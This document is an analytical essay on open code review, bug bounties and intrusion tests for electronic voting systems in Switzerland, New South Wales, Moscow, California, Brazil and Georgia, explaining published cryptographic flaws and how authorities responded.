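The program that runs in the voter's browser had the same omission. Lewis, Pereira and Teague explained in *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome* that a malicious version of that program could submit a nonsense vote with a false proof that it matched the voter's choice. The servers would send back the right codes, which the voter would check against the paper sheet and accept. This broke individual verifiability, which the system already in use was supposed to provide.

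Haines and colleagues later described further weaknesses. One proof covered only the product of a voter's codes, and different codes can have the same product, as 3 × 10 and 5 × 6 do. A cheating program could get the right code for an important question by shifting the error onto a minor one. Not everyone agreed that this was a problem, and it is doubtful that the attack would have worked in a real election, because the version 1.0 code refused to return any codes if one was wrong. Another attack needed rigged voting parameters and a dishonest server working with the browser program, but the voter would have received all the expected codes and the auditors would have found nothing wrong. The researchers generated suitable parameters in a few hours on an ordinary laptop.

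### The official intrusion test

While the researchers were reading the code, the authorities ran a public test in which anyone could attack the live system. It lasted from 25 February to 24 March 2019 and offered up to 50,000 Swiss francs for a single report. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), the official final report on the test, states that of the 3,186 people who registered, 1,090 people or teams logged in and 822 people drew voting cards. Eighty people sent in 173 reports. The organisers accepted 16, all of them breaches of good practice rather than ways to break in, and Swiss Post paid a total of 2,000 francs for them.

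The final report also states that researchers outside the test had found three serious flaws by studying the published material. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), a press release from 29 March, allows a direct comparison:

| | Intrusion test | Source code review up to 29 March |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 173 | 84 |
| Accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical | 0 | 3 |

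A third of the reports from people who read the code were accepted, compared with less than a tenth of those from participants in the intrusion test. Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* mentions that the group received 2,500 francs as its share of a bounty from Swiss Post. That share was more than all the intrusion test participants earned together.

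More attackers would not have changed the result much. Participants tried to break in from outside, while the critical flaws concerned what someone in control of a server, or of the program on a voter's device, could do. The rules excluded attacks on voters' devices, cantons and printers, as well as forged messages to staff and attempts to overload the system. Some of these limits had a reason, since an overload attack would have ruined the test for everyone else, but they left out much of what could go wrong in an election.

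Swiss Post announced that around 3,200 international IT experts had "inflicted targeted attacks" on the system, but nearly two thirds of the registrations never led to a login, and the organisers themselves assumed that some participants were interested citizens rather than experts. Those who tried were unable to break in during the four weeks of the test. The final report suggests that the test may also have helped indirectly, because the publicity probably drew more people to the code. The organisers concluded that the most valuable reports had come from the source code and that future rewards should cover such findings.

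### Why the certifiers and the security proof missed the flaws

sVote came with a formal proof of security, and Haines and colleagues saw no reason to think that the reasoning about the shuffle was wrong. The trouble was in its assumptions. Scytl's proof treated the shuffle as sound, relying on Bayer and Groth's own analysis. Their analysis in turn assumed that nobody knew the trapdoor, and Scytl's proof didn't model how the servers generated the public numbers.

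The flaw in the decryption proofs went unnoticed for a different reason. The document with the security proof described a version of the decryption proofs that appears to be correct, but the specification and the code contained another version, so the mathematicians had in effect examined a different system from the one Scytl built.

A reviewer who checked the code against the specification would not have noticed the trapdoor either, since the specification described the same insecure procedure. The instructions for auditors didn't include checking the public numbers. Scytl later said the code base already contained a proper method for generating them. Haines and colleagues replied that the code was so convoluted that, as far as they knew, none of the official audits had noticed the system wasn't using that method.

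The mistake was also easy to make. Haines and colleagues found the same naive method in several other vote-shuffling programs, including one part of a library from the Bern university where Haenni worked. That part was a student project, and the researchers believed that the real elections that used the library had relied on the secure version.

In *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, a press release from the day of the first report, Swiss Post admitted that somebody had already identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Publishing the code let outsiders see that the repair was missing and say so in public, and Scytl then made the correction at once. A certificate isn't worth much if the certifier hasn't checked whether old findings have been repaired.

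Later evidence suggests that the gap between what reviewers check and what runs is a general problem. In *Verified but Not Secure*, Haines and Rose (2026) count ten weaknesses in Swiss Post's system and Belenios, another closely studied voting system. Six were exploitable, and none was in the audited core.

### Testing the replies

Swiss Post's main defence was that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders. This is a fair point about outside attacks, because the trapdoor did not help anyone break in. But universal verifiability is meant to catch insiders, since voters who could trust the operator's staff and suppliers would not need a mathematical proof. The Swiss rules also assumed that all but one of the mixing servers might be dishonest, and a single dishonest server could exploit the trapdoor. The Chancellery accepted this argument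 and found that the system did not meet the legal requirements.

Swiss Post added that the new system had never run a real vote and that the flaw did not affect the old one. That was true of the trapdoor, since version 1.0 had no universal verifiability to break. But 17 days later, on 29 March, Swiss Post announced that another error did affect the old system, which Thurgau, Neuchâtel, Fribourg and Basel-Stadt had used since 2016.

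This time the company said it could rule out manipulation of past votes, because an attack would have produced invalid votes that show up when the system decrypts the ballot box. Haines and colleagues agree that such votes would probably be noticeable. But the formal audit in version 2.1 would still have passed, because it put invalid ballots in a separate file and checked only that they were invalid. According to the specification, such errors should "usually" not happen. A nonsense entry would also not necessarily stand out where voters write in names, since some voters write nonsense.

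A past election without unexplained invalid votes is therefore good evidence that nobody used this attack on a large scale. It can't rule out manipulation in general, especially since the people who found the flaw had read only a small part of the code. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019) is more careful than Swiss Post and says only that there was no indication of manipulation.

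### An election in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales used Scytl software in its internet voting system, iVote, and had not published the code. *Response to questions on notice* (Campbell, 2020), a letter from the director of Scytl's Australian branch to a parliamentary committee, gives the dates. iVote opened on 11 March 2019. The paper on the trapdoor appeared the next day, and Scytl confirmed that iVote had the same flaw. The company delivered a patch on 15 March, eight days before election day. More than 230,000 people used iVote in that election, according to Scytl's *Source code for 2019 NSW state election online voting released*.

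The patch could still arrive in time because iVote shuffled the votes only after voting had closed, on a machine with no connection to other computers. SBS's *Serious flaw hits NSW voting system* quotes the state's electoral commission as arguing that an attacker would need physical access to that machine, the right credentials and the right code. Keeping the machine offline gives real protection against outsiders but much less against the people who work with it, whose honesty the proof of shuffle was meant to establish.

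Campbell complained that the researchers had never contacted Scytl directly and that the company got the paper only through a customer. Scytl did need to know, because it had to write the patch and knew where else it had sold the software. The researchers had told the system's owner and its regulator, who passed the warning on or could have done so. The researchers didn't know which other countries had the flaw, because many of Scytl's customers kept their code secret. A private report to Scytl might have produced the same patch, but it would not have told voters in New South Wales that they were using a seriously flawed system. The history of the error since 2017 gives little reason to rely on private reports alone.

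The commission handled the flaw in the decryption proofs less well. On 24 March, the day after the election, it said it was confident that the flaw was not relevant to iVote. In July it opened the code to approved reviewers, who had to keep any flaw confidential for 45 days after reporting it. Teague joined that programme and, working from Scytl's description of the protocol, showed that a slightly modified attack worked on iVote. Computerworld's *Flaw in NSW’s iVote platform confirmed by researcher* (2019) quotes Teague on the commission's March statement: "that assessment was incorrect".

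Teague reported the flaw in September and published it in November, almost eight months after the election. Scytl replied that nobody could exploit it undetected or on a large scale, but the commission still installed an improved proof. By March 2020 the programme had received 74 applications for access and one report, from someone who already knew what to look for.

### Switzerland without internet voting

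Swiss Post withdrew its system from the national vote of 19 May 2019. Six other cantons could still use the canton of Geneva's system, which the flaw did not affect. SwissCommunity's *E-voting currently on hold* (2019) reports that Geneva, which had already decided to stop developing its system, shut it down in June with immediate effect. That left the country without internet voting. The same month, the federal government postponed its plan to make internet voting a regular option, and no canton used sVote in October's federal elections.

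Meanwhile the Chancellery reviewed how it certified and licensed such systems, and commissioned three outside examinations of the version the four cantons had been using. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*, a security company examined how Swiss Post operated the system, Haenni and two colleagues examined the cryptographic code, and Pereira and Teague examined the protocol. By the summer, two people who had refused Swiss Post's conditions in February were working as official reviewers. Swiss Post later rebuilt the system under much more open terms.

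## Switzerland since 2021: permanent public review with rewards

In spring 2020 Swiss Post acquired the rights to develop Scytl's voting system independently, as Cortier, Debant and Gaudry recount in *A privacy attack on the Swiss Post e-voting system* (2021). It reworked the protocol and the code, corrected the flaws from 2019, and began publishing the new system in stages in 2021. Voters first used it in 2023, so reviewers had about two years to examine it beforehand.

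Since 2021, anyone has been allowed to read the voting system's code and specifications and publish what they find. Swiss Post pays for confirmed flaws year-round and holds public intrusion tests in the summer. The Federal Chancellery separately pays academics to examine new versions of the system and a security company to examine how Swiss Post runs it.

### Terms for the public and for the examiners

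A person who finds a flaw can report it on GitLab, where Swiss Post publishes the code, or by encrypted email or an online form. Swiss Post offers between €100 and €230,000 for a confirmed report, depending on its severity. Finders who want the money must register and identify themselves, and they must keep reports of high or critical severity confidential at first, under coordinated disclosure. Similar conditions applied in 2019 to everyone who wanted to read the code, but they now apply only to people who choose to take part.

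In the intrusion test, attackers work on a copy of the voting environment, where they can go through a complete vote. In July 2026, Swiss Post switched off some of its network defences for 20 selected testers, the first time it had done so. Its spokesman, Dauner (2026), concedes in *Ensuring greater security* that these conditions differ from a real vote but argues that they allow deeper testing. The change was sensible because the 2019 test had revealed little about what an attacker inside the system could do.

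The academic examiners get more help than the public. For *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System* (2026), their review of the 2025 versions, Haenni, Koenig and Locher received specifications with the changes highlighted and met Swiss Post and the Chancellery online in July. They entered each finding in a shared issue tracker that the Chancellery had set up in 2024. Swiss Post released corrected versions in August and October, while the review was still under way. The tracker gives the status of every finding, which makes it harder to leave an old error uncorrected, as Scytl had done. But the published report now reproduces the findings without discussing them separately, so outsiders get less explanation than before.

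Haenni and colleagues raised 27 issues in 2025. By the time they finished, Swiss Post had delivered corrections for 3 and planned them for 11. It had "clarified" the other 13, which means only that it had replied. Another 62 issues from 2024 were still waiting for planned corrections. The backlog is less serious than these numbers suggest, because an issue need not be a vulnerability. One of the 27 only suggested removing an unnecessary loop from an algorithm. More than a hundred other issues no longer needed attention.

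Swiss Post has put off most of the open issues until version 2.0, announced for 2026 or 2027, which will have a completely redesigned cryptographic protocol. The examiners understand that some improvements the Chancellery wants are too hard to build into the current protocol. The redesign may well be worth it, but it will make much of the existing review obsolete, and specialists will have to study the new protocol almost from scratch.

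### More than 500 reports

By 20 June 2024, Swiss Post had received 344 reports since the programme began in early 2021. It had confirmed five high-severity findings and no critical ones, and had paid out €193,950. Two later batches added 103 and 85 reports, for a total of at least 532. The actual total is probably higher, because these batches cover only about four of the 25 months after June 2024.

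A confirmation rate can be calculated from Swiss Post's figures for three periods. The figures for the first two periods come from *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (Swiss Post, 2021) and *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (Swiss Post, 2025). Those for the third come from *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026), an article on the latest intrusion test.

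| Period | Reports | Confirmed | Confirmation rate | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2021 | 18 | 10 | 56% | 2 |
| July to September 2025 | 103 | 5, with 14 undecided | 6% of those decided | 0 |
| Intrusion test, July 2026 | 85 | 6 | 7% | 1 |

The 2026 rate is close to the 9% in the 2019 intrusion test, and such tests probably attract many casual participants. The two bounty periods are easier to compare, although the 2025 figures include at least one finding from that summer's intrusion test. Even if Swiss Post confirmed all 14 undecided reports, the 2025 rate would only reach 18%.

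Most of this fall comes from a large increase in bad reports. Swiss Post accepted 10 reports and rejected 8 in four months of 2021, then accepted 5 and rejected 84 in three months of 2025. AI-written reports may be part of the reason, as they were at curl. The confirmation rate therefore reflects who is sending reports more than the quality of the code.

Severity is more informative, and it also fell. Two of the ten confirmed findings from late 2021 were of high severity, while all five from 2025 were low and none concerned the cryptography. Payments followed a similar pattern. Dauner puts the total paid by July 2026 at around €246,000, which leaves only about €52,000 for the two years after June 2024. Swiss Post then paid another 38,000 francs in rewards for the July 2026 test, partly for a high-severity flaw that could have made the voting server unavailable but did not endanger the votes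 already cast.

### Fewer flaws or fewer capable readers

A falling count of serious flaws can mean that the code has improved or that fewer capable people are reading it. The code probably has improved. In 2021 Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who publishes as Reversemode, found that a malicious USB stick could overwrite files on the computer that prepares the election, letting an attacker run their own program there. He writes in *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* that the system has since become much better and that this kind of attack no longer works. He has no obvious reason to overstate the improvement, though he does recommend Swiss Post's bounty programme.

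Santamarta's record also supports the other explanation. He made seven of the ten confirmed findings in late 2021, including all six in the source code. If someone that productive turns to other work, the number of findings drops sharply even if the code stays the same. In 2026 he still ranked first in the bounty programme.

Swiss Post can't settle the question by counting visitors. According to Dauner, 5,479 internet addresses from 107 countries reached the 2026 test, up from 2,600 from 54 countries the year before. But one person can use several addresses, and a visitor who spends an afternoon trying to break into a web page is unlikely to notice a mistake in a cryptographic proof.

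The academic examination is a better check because its reviewers are certainly capable and certainly read the material. Between July and September 2025, bounty hunters reported no confirmed flaw in the cryptographic protocol. Haenni and his two colleagues, who worked from June to December, raised 27 issues with the protocol and the software. These issues differ in kind from the bounty's confirmed flaws, so the comparison doesn't prove that the hunters missed any vulnerabilities, but it does show that a quarter with no confirmed flaws is weak evidence that specialists would find nothing to correct.

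### Checking the signature but not the signer

One of the serious early findings concerned digital signatures, which the parts of the system use to prove where their messages come from. The receiver has to check that the signature is valid and that it belongs to the expected sender. Thomas Haines, one of the researchers who had exposed the trapdoor in 2019, reported in March 2021 that many parts of the new system checked only that the signature was valid, so they could accept a message signed by the wrong sender.

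The mistake undermined the codes that voters use to check their votes. Four servers, called control components, help generate these codes, and one honest server should be enough to stop the others from faking one. But a dishonest server could send a message in the honest server's name, sign it with its own valid key and have it accepted. While the election was being prepared, attackers could have supplied all four contributions to the codes this way. They could then change a vote and still show the voter the code for the original choice.

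Swiss Post rated the flaw's severity as high and corrected it in release 0.15, before the system's first real vote. It also credits Haines, Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira with finding a related attack, in which an impostor could replace the public key that encrypts the votes.

Voters would not have noticed the first attack, but the auditors' software should have caught it later. Haines could not confirm this in March 2021 because Swiss Post had not yet published the relevant part of that software. When an organization publishes code in stages, reviewers may find a flaw before they can judge how serious it is.

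This finding resulted from the bounty programme and the code released by then, since the Chancellery's examination of the new system began only in July 2021. Haines, Pereira and Teague then joined that examination. Because the same few specialists work in more than one part of the Swiss arrangement, its parts are less independent than they look.

### A ballot box with one ballot

Véronique Cortier, Alexandre Debant and Pierrick Gaudry, of the French research laboratory LORIA, found a way for dishonest servers to learn how a chosen person had voted. To see how it works, write an encrypted vote as

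$$(g^r,\; m\,h^r) \quad \text{with} \quad h = g^{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}$$

Here $m$ is the vote, $r$ is a random number, and $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the four parts of the secret key. Each control component shuffles the votes and uses its part of the key to remove one layer of encryption, by dividing the second number by $(g^r)^{x_i}$. Nobody can read a vote until all four layers are gone. The first three components hold their own parts of the key. An electoral board holds the fourth part and gives it to the last component only after auditors have approved the work of the other three.

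Three dishonest servers still lack the honest server's part of the key. They can't steal it, but they can trick the honest server into using it for them. Suppose that the second server is honest and the attackers want to know how Alice voted:

1. The first server receives a separate ballot box for each local area, because the canton publishes local results. It adds an extra box that contains only a copy of Alice's encrypted vote.
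2. The second server shuffles every box and removes its layer of encryption. Shuffling a single vote hides nothing.
3. The third server removes its own layer, keeps a copy of Alice's box and deletes that box from the data that the auditors will see.
4. The auditors find everything in order, and the board releases the last part of the key.
5. The fourth server uses it to remove the last layer and reads Alice's vote.

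The attackers also need the server that receives the votes, which may be able to identify Alice's encrypted vote from an internet address. This is a large conspiracy, but the Swiss rules explicitly cover it, since they require secrecy as long as one of the four control components is honest. Here the second server was honest and followed the protocol fully.

Cortier and colleagues trace the flaw to two practical decisions. To keep the control components simple and fast, the designers left the checking to the auditors, who started only after three of the servers had finished. The system also handled many ballot boxes at once, whereas its security proofs assumed a single election with a single box. As in 2019, the proofs covered a simpler system than the one Swiss Post was building. Cortier and colleagues proposed that each server should itself check that the votes it receives come from the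 real ballot box through valid shuffles.

They sent the attack to Swiss Post confidentially through GitLab. Swiss Post acknowledged it, made it public and promised to fix the system. It also paid them €40,000, about a fifth of all rewards paid by mid-2024. This finding, too, came from published documents and the bounty. An intrusion test would have been very unlikely to reveal either flaw, for the same reason as in 2019.

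### Six people with access to four servers

Both attacks matter because the rules rely heavily on one honest control component out of four. This assumes that the four are separate, and the published code can't show whether they are. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2025) reports that all six members of the responsible team had access to all four control components when examiners from Orange Cyberdefense visited a Swiss Post data centre on 17 September 2025.

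The federal ordinance forbids anyone with access to one control component from having access to another. If a single employee can access all four, an attacker may need to bribe or threaten only that person, and the mathematics that protects against three compromised servers is of little use. The ordinance also requires a second person to be involved whenever someone accesses the components, but the log for the most recent work on the machines contained only one name.

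Adamiste reports no sign that anyone had abused this access. Swiss Post acted quickly. From 7 October, staff no longer knew the codes to the safes that held the keys, so they could work on the machines only under supervision. Swiss Post also gave each control component a separate rack with its own lock. By December the examiners had received a detailed report on the changes and considered both problems solved.

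The examination covered 124 requirements, and the examiners judged overall compliance to be high. For most requirements, however, they relied on documents and interviews, and assumed that the staff were honest and that the documented measures were in place. They directly observed only one part of the system, a room with control components, and both serious findings came from that room. This is a good reason to visit more rooms, especially because the same company had already carried out four examinations or follow-ups of Swiss Post's operations since the system's redesign.

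The bounty programme depends on such arrangements too. Two of the five flaws that Swiss Post confirmed in the summer of 2025 were in a program that print offices use to check voting cards. A specially prepared file could make the program write data to the wrong folder. Swiss Post rated both flaws as low because the program runs offline and two people must always be present, but it still corrected them. The rating may be right, and the data centre is a separate site with different staff, but a bounty hunter who reads the code cannot check whether two people are actually present.

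### Three USB sticks in Basel

On 5 March 2026, three days before a national vote, the canton of Basel-Stadt warned the Federal Chancellery that it might be unable to decrypt its electronic votes. Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reports that the canton blamed the USB sticks it needed to open the electronic ballot box. The canton said that the problem was unrelated to Swiss Post's system and that there was no sign of manipulation by third parties. About 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online. The canton eventually had to leave 2,048 votes uncounted because, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026), every key to the ballot box had failed.

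The uncounted votes would not have changed the national results. But cantonal investigators then found indications that led the public prosecutor to open a criminal case on an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* reports that the canton suspended its online voting until the end of the year and that an external investigation was to look into the failure.

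Santamarta used the published code and specifications to work out what had probably been on the sticks. People had been able to vote and receive their codes, so the election setup must have worked. The missing data was something the system creates during setup but doesn't need until the count, and the electoral board's part of the decryption key fits this description. The software derives it from long passwords that the board members choose, then erases the passwords from its memory. If the members kept the only copies of their passwords on the three sticks, nobody could have recovered the key.

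Santamarta doesn't believe that three secure USB sticks could fail at the same time by chance. He suspects that someone repeatedly entered a wrong PIN until the sticks erased themselves, perhaps to discredit online voting. If each stick had a 1% chance of failing in the months before the count, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But they may well have had a common cause. If the canton bought identical sticks and stored and handled them together, a single defect or mistake could have ruined all three. Sabotage is possible, and his reconstruction of what the sticks contained is convincing, but he can't tell from the code who handled them.

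No result from the criminal case or the external investigation appears to be public as of early December 2026. The official decisions so far concern voters' rights. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that on 17 March the cantonal government upheld a complaint from a voter living in Alsace and acknowledged a violation of her political rights. She appealed because she also wanted the government to address whether the canton's State Chancellery had neglected its duty of care. The Federal Supreme Court declared her appeal inadmissible because the government had already granted her original request.

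In an interview with Swissinfo, political scientist Michael Hermann rejected the canton's claim that the failure was unrelated to the voting system. He argued that a system should be secure enough to make such human errors impossible. No system can meet that standard, but he was right to count the people and the USB sticks as part of the system. Verifiability would have let auditors detect altered votes, but it could not recover votes that nobody could decrypt. A careful reader of the specification might have warned cantons to keep spare copies of the passwords, but finding out whether Basel had any would have required inspecting its procedures.

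The Federal Chancellery replied that the trials are meant to provide experience and that the incident showed the need for them. Other cantons have continued their trials. Five offered online voting in the national vote of 29 November 2026, including Neuchâtel, which had not offered it since 2019. Graubünden plans to extend online voting from 28 to 48 of its 100 municipalities in February 2027, which would give about two thirds of its voters access.

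## Moscow, California, Brazil and Georgia: voting systems under different terms of access

Switzerland rewrote its voting system around the time it relaxed the terms for reading the code, so the Swiss record alone can't show how much those terms matter. Moscow published its code, California gave code to chosen academics, and Brazil let testers see it briefly under supervision. Researchers studied the scanners used in Georgia without having the code. The comparison is rough because these places differ in many ways besides access, but outsiders found serious flaws in every case.

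### Moscow: a 12-hour challenge

In September 2019, voters in 3 of Moscow's 45 districts could elect their member of the city parliament over the internet. The city posted some of the system's code on 17 July, less than eight weeks before the vote, and offered rewards of up to two million roubles, about $30,000. In one well-designed challenge, the organisers published public keys and some encrypted messages, and an attacker could win by decrypting the messages within 12 hours, the length of the voting day. Pierrick Gaudry, who later helped find the one-ballot attack on the Swiss system, recovered the secret keys in minutes. *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (Gaudry and Golovnev, 2019) describes the attack.

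The system used the same kind of encryption as Helios. Its public key is $h = g^x$ modulo a prime $p$, and anyone who can work out $x$ can read every vote. Moscow's primes had fewer than 256 bits, or at most 78 digits. Nobody could try every possible $x$ at that size, but there is a shortcut. Take $p = 83$ and $g = 2$, and look for powers of 2 that split into small factors:

$$2^7 \equiv 45 = 3^2 \cdot 5 \qquad 2^{17} \equiv 15 = 3 \cdot 5 \pmod{83}$$

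Dividing one equation by the other gives $3 \equiv 2^{-10}$, which is the same as $2^{72}$ because the powers of 2 repeat after 82 steps, so $5 \equiv 2^{17-72} = 2^{-55} \equiv 2^{27}$. If the public key is 50, which is $2 \cdot 5^2$, the secret exponent must be $1 + 27 + 27 = 55$, found from two equations instead of a search through 82 exponents.

Key length matters because, with a longer prime, numbers that split completely into small factors are rarer and the attacker needs many more of them. Researchers first managed the calculation for primes of about Moscow's size in the mid-1990s, using a great deal of computing power. Gaudry used a refined version of the method on an ordinary four-core PC and broke the system's three keys in 425, 507 and 314 seconds.

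The software encrypted each vote in three layers, each with its own key, perhaps to make up for the short primes. But an attacker can break each key separately, so the extra layers only triple the work, to about 21 minutes on one PC or less than nine minutes on three.

The choice of software mattered more. SageMath, a free mathematics program, had not finished after four days. Magma, another such program, needed almost 24 hours on a 64-core server. Only CADO-NFS, a specialised program, was fast enough, and it sometimes failed on numbers of this size until the researchers repaired it. A competent tester with the usual tools could easily have concluded that the keys could not be broken within the voting day.

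The city replaced the three layers with a single 1,024-bit key. Gaudry and Golovnev estimated that breaking it within 12 hours would take billions of processor cores. The old keys were probably limited in size by the programming language of the blockchain, the shared record that stored the ballots, because the largest ordinary whole number in that language has 256 bits. The designers had no time to write code for larger numbers in that language, so they moved the decryption off the blockchain, which was a substantial change a few weeks before an election.

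Alexander Golovnev then showed in *An Attack on the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (2019) that the repaired encryption still leaked information. Modulo 23, for example, only half of the numbers from 1 to 22 are squares: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18. Multiplying a number by a square doesn't change whether it is a square. The second half of an encrypted vote is $m h^r$, where $m$ is the candidate's number. In the repaired code, $h^r$ was always a square, so the result was a square only if $m$ was one.

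Suppose that $h = 8$ and the candidates have the numbers 3 and 5. If the random number $r$ is 4, then $h^r$ is 2 and the two votes are encrypted as 6 and 10. If $r$ is 1, they are encrypted as 1 and 17. The encrypted numbers change with $r$, but a vote for candidate 3 always gives a square and a vote for candidate 5 never does. A computer can instantly check whether a number is a square, even if the number is very long. If two candidates dominated a district and only one of their numbers was a square, an observer could read most of the votes as they came in.

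The designers at first denied that this was a threat. On 28 August they held a final public test with two candidate numbers, exactly one of which was a square. The published code was still vulnerable, but the program sent to volunteers' browsers already contained a fix, so anyone who reviewed the public code that week was studying a different program from the one in use. The city updated the public version on 6 September, two days before the election.

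Publishing the code led to two repairs within weeks. The challenge helped because its question was narrow and had a clear answer. Reviewers could say much less about the system as a whole, since the city had published no specification and kept changing the design. Gaudry and Golovnev considered these the main problems and expected a specification to reveal further attacks.

More than 10,000 people voted online, and in one of the three districts fewer than 100 votes separated the two leading candidates. The organisers put the decryption key on the blockchain that evening so that voters could check the count, but cut off access a few hours later. Journalists at Meduza, an online newspaper, had saved a copy and decrypted 9,810 ballots. The results raised questions about the election's fairness that could not be settled from the data.

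### California: eight weeks with the source code

California's 2007 review shows how much appointed reviewers can find when they have the code, the machines and an official prepared to act. Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State, could approve voting machines or withdraw approval. She commissioned the University of California to examine systems the state had already certified.

In the California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review*, six or seven people read the source code for each of three voting systems, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Another two or three read each system's documentation, including earlier test reports. A "red team" tried to break into each system, and other reviewers checked whether people with disabilities could use the machines. This combination covered more than either Swiss test of 2019, in which most of the attackers hadn't studied the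 code and the people reading the code had no machines to attack.

Work began on 31 May, according to the digital rights group EFF, and finished on 27 July. Bowen had to decide by 3 August because California had moved its presidential primary forward to February. The Brad Blog's notes, *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen’s ‘Top-To-Bottom Review’ of Voting Systems*, record that she regretted the lack of time. She also explained that the reviewers had not been asked to examine past elections or search for malicious code.

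Even so, they found serious vulnerabilities in all three systems. J. Alex Halderman, one of the reviewers, recalls on Princeton University's CITP Blog that they found ways to infect Diebold machines with vote-stealing software. Bowen published the reports, withdrew her approval of all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. If a machine crashed during voting, for instance, officials had to take it out of service, check all its votes by hand and reinstall its software before using it again. She also limited the number of Diebold and Sequoia electronic machines.

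An appointed review works only if the owner hands over the code. Nextgov's *Studies find coding flaws persist* (2008) reports that five of the eight manufacturers Bowen asked did not. Four of them were leaving the Californian market anyway. The fifth, ES&S, supplied Los Angeles County and missed the deadline. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that refusing to cooperate carried no penalty, then added in an update that Bowen had withdrawn approval from the ES&S system because ES&S had not cooperated. Reviewers did eventually examine that system, and it received conditional approval in January 2008.

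Schneier also objected that the state's declared purpose put public confidence ahead of security. This is a reasonable worry about any government-commissioned review, but a government that only wanted to reassure voters probably would not have withdrawn approval from its voting machines six months before a primary.

Other states could read the same reports, but in Georgia no official with the necessary authority chose to act on them. According to Halderman, Georgia kept using the Diebold system statewide until the end of 2019 without installing repairs for the flaws. It stopped because a federal judge ordered it to replace the machines.

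### Brazil: a few days under supervision

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court runs the country's elections and has kept its voting machine software largely secret. From time to time it holds Public Security Tests, in which outsiders can examine the code and attack a machine for a few days under supervision. In slides about the 2012 test, Aranha (2016) complains that participants could not use pen or paper and could test only the voting machine.

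Diego Aranha and three colleagues from the University of Brasília quickly found a serious flaw. The voting machine saves votes in shuffled order so that nobody can match the first vote to the first voter. Aranha's team searched the code for "rand", which appears in the names of many random-number functions, and found that the shuffle depended only on the time.

Ordinary random number generators calculate their output from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same shuffle. Brazil's voting machine shuffled votes using the current time in whole seconds as the seed. Ten votes can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, but someone who knows the hour in which the program chose its seed has only 3,600 seeds to try. The machine also logged the time of each vote, so anyone who had recovered the order of the votes and noted when a person voted could look up that person's choices.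 *Software Vulnerabilities in the Brazilian Voting Machine*, by Aranha, Karam and colleagues, analyzes the software in detail.

The electoral court switched to a better source of random numbers. Aranha wanted it to remove the file altogether, which would have been safer because there would then be no shuffled votes for anyone to put back in order.

His team had also warned in 2012 that many machines shared the same secret keys and stored them insecurely. When he returned with a different team in 2017, the keys were still the same on every machine and were written directly into the source code. Anyone allowed to read the code, including the testers, could copy them. In *Execução de código arbitrário na urna eletrônica brasileira*, Aranha, Barbosa and colleagues describe how they used the keys to read the memory cards that install the voting software. They found two components without signatures,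 which let them insert their own code and opened the way to complete control of the machine.

According to Aranha's 2018 slides, officials maintained that nobody could modify the voting machine's programs and that the machine was not vulnerable to external attacks. The demonstration contradicts the first claim. The second may be true of attackers who never touch the equipment, but election staff and suppliers handle the memory cards. Aranha objected that the authorities completely ignored attacks by insiders. Swiss Post gave a similar answer about its own insiders in 2019, and the Swiss authorities rejected it.

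Keys were a problem again in the 2019 test. *Subversão de contêiner criptográfico e alteração de dados na urna eletrônica brasileira* describes how a team from Brazil's Federal Police, de Sousa, Peixinho and Wanner, extracted private keys from the computer that prepares the machines' software. The team did not breach the votes or their secrecy.

These tests produced useful findings, but a test that found nothing would prove little. A few days are enough to search for a suspicious word or notice a key in the code, but specialists took weeks to find the Swiss trapdoor, even though they could take notes and consult one another. Inviting outsiders back also does not guarantee a thorough repair, since Brazil's shared keys remained for at least five years after the first warning. Aranha considers publishing the software desirable but insufficient, and wants an anonymous physical record of each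 vote so that officials can recount an election without relying on the machines.

### Georgia: a repair that nobody installed

Georgia replaced its Diebold machines with equipment from Dominion, since sold and renamed Liberty Vote. Voters make their choices on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot that they feed into a scanner. The scanner gives each ballot's electronic record a number that is supposed to hide the order in which people voted. Many places release these records so that outsiders can examine the results.

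The numbers do little to hide the order in which ballots were scanned. They work like a roll of a million numbered tickets in a jumbled order, with an identical roll in every scanner of the same model. Each scanner starts at a random place on the roll and gives each ballot the next ticket. The numbers look random to anyone who sees only a few, but a person who knows the roll can use them to put the ballots back in the order they were scanned. If that person also knows the order in which people voted, they can match the ballots to the voters.

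Four researchers, including Halderman, worked this out in 2022 from public data, without the source code or a voting machine (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, *DVSorder*, 2024). Dominion had generated the numbers with a basic method known since the 1970s to be insecure, which it had only disguised. Federal and state authorities nevertheless certified at least 11 versions of the affected products. Researchers had found a badly shuffled record in a voting machine as early as 2004, and Aranha's team found another in Brazil, so certifiers had good reason to check for this mistake.

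Reading the code would have made the discovery much easier, as the Brazilian case suggests, but secrecy did not prevent it because the method could be worked out from the scanners' output. At the time, parts of 21 states and Canada used the scanners, and at least 11 states had already put vulnerable records online. Dealing with the flaw was harder than finding it, because a software update can protect future elections but not records that people have already downloaded.

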